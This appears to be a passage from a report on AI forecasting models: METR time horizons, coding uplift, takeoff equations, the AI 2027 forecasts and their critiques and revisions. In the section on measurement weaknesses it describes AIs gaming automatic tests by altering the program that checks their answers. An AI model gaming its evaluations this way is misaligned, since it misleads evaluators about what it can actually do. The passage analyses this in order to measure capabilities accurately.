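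Modellers sometimes use these models to explain a forecast they already hold rather than to find one. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the timeline and takeoff forecasts published with the AI 2027 scenario were mainly an explanation of its authors' reasoning. They finished these forecasts fairly late, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. A model can explain someone's reasoning well and still be a poor guide to dates. The Project claims more confidently that it uses models to find answers, describing modelling as a way to weigh many considerations openly instead of in one's head.

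### Three ways to date the automated coder

The original model used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would require. Forecasters extend METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for an AI to replace a company's programmers. But nobody knows how long that is, and Kokotajlo has asked whether one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years.

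Suppose an AI's horizon is 10 hours today and doubles every four months. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or about four doublings, so the AI would reach that horizon in about 16 months. A hundred years of work is about 200,000 hours, or just over 14 doublings, which would take almost five years.

The forecast also depends on whether the doublings speed up. An AI that beats people at tasks of any length has, in effect, an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Kokotajlo and his colleagues therefore prefer a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If each took 10% less time in the example above, the AI would reach the 100-year horizon after about 31 months and an infinite one after 40. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing only the parameter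 that controls this speed-up can move the automated coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call these "huge weaknesses" and add two other methods. Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus one, the extra speed that AI provides. If this quantity doubles every D months, then

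months until the automated coder = D × log₂[(U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

Here U₀ is the uplift now and U₁ is the uplift at which coding counts as automated. Kokotajlo's median guesses are 2 for U₀, 20 for U₁ and five months for D. Uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings of five months each, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives a forecast of May 2028.

There is reason to expect uplift minus one to grow exponentially. Suppose AI does a share f of the work almost instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed. The job then takes 1 − f of the time it used to, so uplift is 1 / (1 − f). An uplift of 2 means that AI does half the work, and an uplift of 20 means that it does 95%. Uplift minus one is f / (1 − f), the automated work divided by the work left for people. Kwa assumes that the automated share follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then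 quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100%. On such a curve, f / (1 − f) grows exponentially as long as effective compute does. In the AI Futures Model, the curve levels off at 105% by default, so AI can eventually do all the work, and uplift grows faster than exponentially as the automated share nears 100%. Kwa finds the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

The uplift method is much less sensitive to its endpoint, U₁. Raising U₁ from 20 to 32, the median value in the full model, adds less than four months to Kokotajlo's result. The present uplift matters more, and the evidence about it conflicts. Staff at the AI company Anthropic reported an average of 4 in April 2026. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other guesses unchanged, the method predicts an automated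 coder in about 13 months if the present uplift is 4 and about 33 months if it is 1.2.

The doubling time is based on similar evidence. Anthropic's surveys suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was ahead of the company's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. Staff may well exaggerate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate to the same degree, the trend may still be informative, but if their enthusiasm has grown along with the technology, part of the trend reflects that enthusiasm rather than an increase in uplift.

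The third method uses revenue. The forecasters fit a curve relating the leading company's annual revenue to the capability of its AI. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI. The forecasters then guess how much the company will earn per year when it first has an automated coder. Revenue is easy to count and shows that customers find AI useful, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers. The method tracks neither. A company could also earn a lot from AI that still needs programmers to supervise it.

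All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement, like agreement among climate models, would be stronger evidence if the methods' errors were independent. The methods use different data, but the same person chose the parameters for each, and the rest of the model is the same in all three. The forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that favored their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

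Kwa's model is a more independent check on the structure of the AI Futures Model. It has 8 parameters instead of 33, does not use time horizons, and does not allow full automation of AI research. Its median date for automating 99% of that research is still in 2032, which suggests that a forecast of very capable AI within a decade does not depend on the larger model's most contested features. Kwa's model is a weaker check on the numbers, because he calls his parameters "educated guesses" and took some of them from other timeline models.

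### The equation behind takeoff

To work out whether AI research will speed up or slow down once AI does it, most takeoff models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the growth of technology. Applied to AI, it reads

growth rate of S = k × R^a × S^(−b)

S is the level of software, measured by how much an AI company can achieve with a fixed amount of computing power. R is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent a is the return to extra effort. It is usually 1 or less, because researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

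While people do the research, research effort (R) is separate from the level of software (S), and a company that wants more effort must hire more people. Once AI does all the research, better software lets the same computers do more of it, so R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(a − b). If the ratio a/b, which economists call the returns to research effort, is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is below 1, progress continues but slows down.

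Each doubling of S takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. Suppose b is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| a | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. They take about three years in the first row and ten in the last, although the first doubling takes the same time in both. Since a is usually 1 or less, a more realistic way to get a ratio of 1.2 is to set a at 1 and b at about 0.83. Ten doublings then take 38 months, which is close to the time in the first row.

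If the doublings in the first row never stopped, infinitely many would occur within about 46 months, and software would become infinitely good. Nobody expects this to happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) explains that growth can head towards infinity at a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. The generation time is how long each trip around the feedback loop takes, since a company has to design, train and test a new AI before that AI can start work on the next. Once this time can shrink no further, growth must fall behind the equation.

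Ord also shows that if the growth rate rose with the logarithm of capability instead of a power of it, capability would always grow faster than exponentially but would never become infinite. Forecasters choose a power mainly because it is simple and covers both fast and slow growth, not because anyone has observed it in research done by AI.

### Estimates of the ratio

If software has been improving at a steady rate, researchers can estimate a/b from past growth rates. Research effort must have grown just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so a times the growth rate of effort equals b times the growth rate of software. The ratio a/b is therefore the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

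The best data come from chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses data from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers record how much each change improves its play. It measures effort by the number of tests the developers ran and estimates the ratio at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. For four other kinds of software, including computer vision, the researchers had only one average growth rate each and measured effort by counting people who published papers. All four median estimates were above 1, but none significantly. Estimates for the US economy as a whole are only about 0.25 to 0.32, so ideas for software seem to run out more slowly than ideas in general.

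GATE uses 1.25 as its default, based on the same research, and allows about an order of magnitude of uncertainty in b. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the ratio for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the ranges around them extend below 1. Ho and Whitfill describe the data on both effort and results as very imperfect.

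The AI Futures Project's figures have changed the most. Its takeoff model for AI 2027 used a ratio of 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another. In the newer model, the 20% slowdown per doubling corresponds to a ratio of about 0.8, counting only improvements in research taste. The forecasters attribute most of the difference to a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves.

These estimates fall on both sides of 1, so a government cannot use them to determine whether takeoff would speed up or die out. The two outcomes differ greatly. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates held and nothing else slowed it. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden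 (2025) guess that such a takeoff has about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

### If experiments need computers

The simple takeoff equation assumes that thinking is the only input to research. But researchers also need computers to run experiments, and better software does not necessarily provide more computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore model research effort as a combination of labour and computing power, which may or may not be able to replace each other.

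Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of labour and computing power. If AI quadruples the labour but the company buys no new computers, effort doubles. Research effort then grows as the square root of S, which halves the effective value of a. A ratio of 1.9 falls to 0.95, and a takeoff that would have sped up slows down instead. The ratio falls further if labour's exponent is below one half, as Kwa assumes, and less if researchers can learn as much from smaller experiments.

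Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power, but the results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues conclude that software alone cannot drive a takeoff if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody yet knows whether they must. They add that data shortages, tasks that AI cannot do, and training runs of three months or more could also slow a takeoff.

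### Whether the loop already sustains itself

AI so far does only part of the research at AI companies, so R does not yet rise in proportion to S. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition under which progress would still accelerate, with no growth in computing power or staff. It multiplies three quantities: the returns to research effort, the gain in AI capability from better software, and the gain in research effort from more capable AI. Progress accelerates if the product is greater than 1.

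One estimate puts the returns to research effort at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Past data suggest that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the feedback loop between AI capabilities and research to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

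Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in engineers' productivity is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than an Anthropic model from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, that equals a gain of about 9% compounded over 16 points (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). These figures imply that the loop does not yet sustain itself.

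The margin is too narrow to rely on. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes engineering, which is only part of research. If the true figure is twofold, the gain is about 4% per point and the loop is much further from sustaining itself. But they also cite an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year when every part of AI development is counted. If research effort only triples in a year, the returns to it are about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their 9% estimate of the gain. That estimate is also an average over more than a year, and they think the gain per point has been rising.

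Even a self-sustaining loop might not affect the whole economy at once. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve AI software from the broader ones that most work requires. AI companies can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI can improve at such tasks by trial and error, but it may take months to find out whether a drug works or a business plan was wise. A takeoff model that treats capability as a single number leaves out this difference, so a forecast of rapid progress in AI research can't be read as a forecast for jobs or medicine.

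Researchers could not tell from the pace of progress whether AI development had passed the threshold either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles. AI development could pass this point before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can also be fast below it, for instance when companies buy more chips. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how much AI contributes to each company's research and how the company divides its spending between staff, experiments and running AIs. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much companies spend on running AIs for research.

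## What past data can and cannot settle about AI models

Time horizons are among the few quantities in these models that anyone has measured directly. The measurements show that AIs complete longer tasks than they used to. But a forecast date also depends on how long this trend will last and whether it is speeding up, and the measurements are consistent with very different answers to those questions.

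### How METR measures a time horizon

METR wanted a single scale for AIs as different as GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and later models that write complex programs. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no existing test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the later models. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and compared the tasks by how long they take people. One set contains 66 single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, contains problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, covers most of the lengths in between.

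The success curve that METR fits to each AI's results is logistic and has the form

success rate / failure rate = (h / t)^k

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the AI's 50% horizon, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A forum user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports METR's first time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If the odds of success on a task of t minutes are (137 / t)^k, then odds of 4 to 1 at 25 minutes make k about 0.8. The same curve gives a 98% horizon of just over one minute, so GPT-5's horizon depends heavily on how much failure its user can accept. The 98% figure is the least certain of the three because it depends on the shape of the curve far from the 50% point.

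### Weak points in the measurements

METR can locate an AI's horizon only if its tests include tasks that the AI usually fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of such tasks. It estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration at that time could have been a statistical artifact.

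Adding longer tasks helps, but METR must then find out how long people take to complete them. In Time Horizon 1.1, its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) reported human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. If those estimates are twice the true times, recent AIs will appear to have longer horizons than they do. Earlier AIs failed nearly all the long tasks, so their horizons would hardly change, and the trend would look steeper than it is.

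The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. Lee gives GPT-5's horizon as 3 hours on METR's later chart, up from the original estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes, although the model had not changed.

Another difficulty is that an AI may cheat on an automatic test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by altering the program that checks its answer. Suppose an AI attempts 20 tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves 8 honestly, passes 6 by cheating and fails the other 6. If the testers count cheating as failure, the success rate is 40%, and with k at 0.8 the horizon is about 5 hours. If they count it as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is about 23 hours. The higher figure overstates what the AI achieved, because it didn't do the six tasks it cheated on. But the lower figure may understate what it can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if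 it had not found the shortcut.

METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work in several ways. A computer can score every task, none requires the AI to deal with other agents, and a single mistake has severe consequences in only a few. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR took its human times from a small and biased sample of people, and argues that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That conclusion is reasonable, but METR's measure is much better for comparing two AIs on self-contained programming tasks, because both are given the same tasks and compared with the same human times.

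METR has tried to fix some of these problems. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and some that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set.

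### One set of measurements, several dates

Even with perfect measurements of existing AIs, forecasters would still have to choose among curves that fit the data. This is the same non-uniqueness problem as in the ridge aquifer example, and a short calculation shows how large it is.

Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a figure chosen for illustration and not the current record. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings away. METR's January 2026 table gives three doubling times, which depend on how far back the fitted data go. The last two columns below assume that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as in the accelerating trend described earlier.

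| Data used | First doubling | Work-year horizon, steady trend | Work-year horizon, accelerating trend | Infinite horizon, accelerating trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.7 years | 1.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.5 years | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.7 years | 2.8 years | 5.4 years |

The accelerating trend in the first row reaches an infinite horizon slightly before the steady trend in the second row reaches a single work-year.

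Waiting for more data would not quickly show which curve is right, because the curves stay close together at first. With a first doubling of 89 days, the steady and accelerating trends differ by 9% after six months and by a factor of about 1.9 after a year. The interval for Opus 4.6 was far wider than either difference. After two years, the steady trend gives a horizon of about 2.4 work-years and the accelerating trend gives about 640. By the time forecasters could easily tell the two trends apart from the measurements, most of the years that a government wanted to plan for would have passed.

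Knowing what causes a trend might help forecasters judge whether it will continue. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster pace will end in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. By then, the share will be too large for companies to increase it tenfold again. Others expect the trend to speed up as AI contributes to research. Both arguments are plausible, and the past time horizons fit either.

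### A critic examines the AI 2027 model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long technical critique of the timeline forecast behind AI 2027. The forecast estimated when a "superhuman coder", a milestone similar to the automated coder, would arrive. titotal read the code as well as the written explanation, and objected more to the model's structure than to its dates.

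In one version of the model, the 80% horizon started at 15 minutes and first doubled in 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to an accelerating trend, in which each doubling took 10% less time. The time needed for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

The total time for n doublings never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes, so the starting horizon has little effect. Going from 15 minutes to ten work-years takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. If the AI started at 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, it would need about 52 doublings. These would take about 45 months, which is only about eight months longer.

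A Reddit user tried this change in the forecasters' own simulation, which also included other trends. The median date moved to 2035, but the most common date was still in 2026. titotal accepted that a curve that eventually goes to infinity can approximate well over a short period, but wanted evidence for this particular curve. The forecasters had treated the 10% figure as certain, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

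titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the data almost equally well, and better than the curves in the AI 2027 model did. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date.

Running the model backwards exposed an inconsistency. The model assumed that AI gradually speeds up research, even in the trend that the forecasters called exponential. Extended into the past, its equations implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. This kind of component test is useful because it requires no knowledge of the future.

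The forecasters' preferred version of the model began with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench. Their explanation showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used dates they had chosen by judgement. Members of the team also widely shared a graph as AI 2027's prediction, though it did not come from the model.

### What the forecasters conceded

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found real mistakes, and paid a $500 reward. They agreed that the graph did not represent the model's typical results and that they should have explained their use of judgement more clearly. They had also argued for acceleration based on the shrinking delay between training an AI and releasing it, but dropped this argument because titotal had shown that the trend was either irrelevant or evidence for the opposite. An updated version of the model already treated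 the speed of the acceleration as uncertain.

The forecasters did not accept that the critique overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They admitted that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, but Lifland found titotal's alternative less plausible. In his view, an AI that can handle a 100-year task probably needs few new skills to handle a 1,000-year task, whereas going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks requires many. titotal doubted this, partly because AIs learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Lifland said that without built-in acceleration, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be significantly less likely, though still more than 10% likely on his other assumptions.

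The remaining disagreement was largely about method. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought a model should include every important factor, even where they had to guess its size, and that an imperfect model was still worth publishing. titotal thought that so little data could not support so many adjustable numbers. Both sides are partly right. Leaving acceleration out of a model amounts to guessing that it is zero, a guess with no better support than 10%. But adding a guessed number doesn't make a forecast more accurate, and it can make the result look as if it came from data.

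### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

All these curves describe performance on tests. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam compared them with data from inside two AI companies. He estimates that AI completes tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. The task lengths inferred from test scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

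OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's coding agents rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula converts these four percentages into rough time horizons if tasks in the first range are treated as 2.8 hours long and tasks in the second as 5.7 hours long.

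| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October result at 80% success agrees with Naam's, which he reached with more detailed data and after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The table may also explain why people can disagree about the same company's progress. At 50% success, the horizon grew almost as fast as on METR's tests, but at 80% it hardly moved.

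The slow growth at 80%, however, depends heavily on one figure. If the March figure for the longer tasks had been 16% instead of 13%, the same calculation would give a starting horizon of only 3 minutes and a doubling time of about three months. Naam's longer series should be less sensitive to one percentage, but it has a problem that more months of data cannot solve. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement might come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. If researchers learn which tasks suit the agents, success rises even when the AI is no better, and if they respond to better AI by giving it vaguer and harder tasks, the figures no longer reflect real progress.

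The gap between tests and work may also be smaller than it looks. METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as two hours long might take an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes. A tenfold difference would reduce Naam's gaps to about three or four times, or roughly two doublings. The longer horizons in his comparison are also partly inferred from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a past relationship in which five points went with one doubling of the horizon. The highest 80% horizon on his copy of METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, though the figures come from different months and models.

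Other evidence supports Naam's basic point. Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had cited rapid growth in METR's horizons and other test scores as evidence for very short timelines. The chart is good evidence against reading a test horizon as the length of job a company can delegate, but it is a weaker answer to the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expected such a gap and, by August 2026, preferred to extrapolate coding uplift.

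The OpenAI data also show that a single horizon hides large differences between types of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A company whose AI has an average horizon of two hours may still need people for some jobs that take minutes.

### Why progress at Anthropic sped up

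METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026 to find out whether AI was already speeding up the company's research. Their main result, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that the scores of Anthropic's models on an internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index covers well-specified tasks, so the result is compatible with Naam's figures for messier work.

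People building takeoff models also need to know what caused the speed-up. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80% of it came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, and thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

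A forecast depends on how much of the extra speed comes from AI. If AI accounts for 80% of it, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If AI accounts for 30%, it makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. Test scores can't separate the effect of AI assistance from that of extra staff, because both make scores rise faster. Climate scientists can distinguish the effects of greenhouse gases from those of a brighter Sun because the two change the atmosphere in different ways.

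METR had other evidence, including interviews and records of how Anthropic's methods had improved. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version because it said the evidence could help competitors. Outsiders can therefore use Anthropic's own figures to check that the index rose faster, but they must largely rely on METR's explanation of why.

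### Testing the other parts

The AI Futures Project now relies most on coding uplift, for which the evidence conflicts. METR has piloted a better way to measure part of this uplift. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone could use AI, the experiment avoids the recruitment problem of METR's earlier uplift study.

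The result still leaves the growth of uplift uncertain, because it compares two AIs and not AI with unaided work. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.25 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 makes them 2.25 times as fast. Uplift minus one, which the forecasters extrapolate, has then grown fivefold, or by 2.3 doublings. If Opus 4.6 already makes people 3 times as fast, Fable 5 makes them 5.4 times as fast, and uplift minus one has grown by only 1.1 doublings. The same result is therefore consistent with doubling times that differ by a factor of two.

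Another METR experiment, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, tested how well AI does research alone. It used a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 worth of effort on each 1% improvement. It gave six AIs up to $10,000 per run to improve a recent record. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR calls the budget at which an AI and a person achieve equal improvement the "expenditure horizon", above which people were the better investment. Its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300.

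Takeoff models assume that a company can turn more AI labour into more research. If AIs run out of good ideas sooner than people do, the extra labour adds less than the models' equations imply. However, the contest covers only one task, and the figure for human cost comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI's estimates.

Research taste, which controls the second stage of the AI Futures Model, has the least evidence. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, AIs designed new evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. OpenAI's researchers said that people had supplied all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that one researcher credited OpenAI's coding agent with key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. These observations suggest that AI's research taste lags behind its coding and may be improving, but they are not enough to calculate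 a rate of improvement.

The way the AI Futures Model was constructed is enough to show that it is inadequate for predicting the year the automated coder will arrive. No data determine its parameter for acceleration, which can move that date by two decades. The component tests are more favourable to the early part of the model, since they show people working faster with newer AIs. METR could make these tests more informative by repeating its fixed task with each new AI and adding a group that works without AI. Forecasters would then have an independent measure of uplift, much as a pumping test gives hydrologists an independent measure of transmissivity.

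## How published AI forecasts have fared and been revised

AI forecasts are now old enough for something like hydrologists' post-audits. AI 2027, published in April 2025, made many predictions for the rest of that year, and its authors have since graded them. They have also moved their predicted dates later, then earlier, and then much earlier in November 2026.

### Grading the first year of AI 2027

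The AI Futures Project compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. One prediction was that coding agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AIs fix faults in real software. The best scores in August 2025 were about 75%. The forecasters expressed the overall result as a pace, which would be 75% if AI took 12 months to make the progress that the scenario fits into 9. They put the pace at about 65% across all such predictions, and later corrected this towards 75%.

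In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project noted that the automated coder would arrive in 2028 if events kept to 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario has a similar AI arriving in March 2027, 23 months after the scenario was published. Those 23 months would become about 35 at 65% of the pace, putting the arrival in March 2028, and about 31 at 75%, putting it in autumn 2027.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, with only one year of results. It is also odd to assume a constant pace for this scenario, in which progress speeds up because AI takes over research. If AI helps researchers less than the forecasters expected, actual progress should fall further behind the scenario each year, though it could catch up if AI helps more.

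### Panels that expected too little

Groups of forecasters without a detailed model have mostly erred in the other direction, underestimating progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI test scores from a professional forecasting firm. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to reach about 13% by mid-2022, but it reached 50%. In July 2022 Lifland, who had also made forecasts, wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* quotes the remark.

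In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, to forecast four AI achievements. On average, the experts gave a probability of about 25% to the results that occurred, and the superforecasters gave about 10%. The superforecasters' median date for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AIs reached that standard in July 2025.

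Four questions about test scores are a small sample, and the same rapid progress could make all four forecasts wrong. The results are still a reason not to treat a panel's late date for advanced AI as the cautious default. They are weaker evidence that the date is wrong, because an AI can pass a mathematics test years before it can run a research project.

### How the authors' dates moved

Newspapers reported in early 2026 that the AI 2027 authors had postponed their forecast. The authors had lengthened their timelines, but the AI Futures Project complained that several articles compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. The two can differ by years. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029,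 when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

The longest consistent record covers Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Lifland: the AI 2027 timeline model, adjusted for its possible faults |
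| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model and new data on programmers |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than in the scenario. Lifland: early results from the new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Little change |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | New data and changed parameters |

The data on programmers came from a METR trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. Lifland later moved his forecast to 2035, mainly because of a change of model.

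The April 2026 revision combined new data with judgement. The forecasters added newly tested AIs and switched to METR's revised time horizons. Partly as a result, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, though no measurement had shown that one year was enough. The lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months. His median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

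By August the forecasters preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, and Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They put the chance of AGI, in the sense above, before 2028 at 35% to 65%. METR's 5 November report on research at Anthropic influenced them most.

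### What METR found at Anthropic

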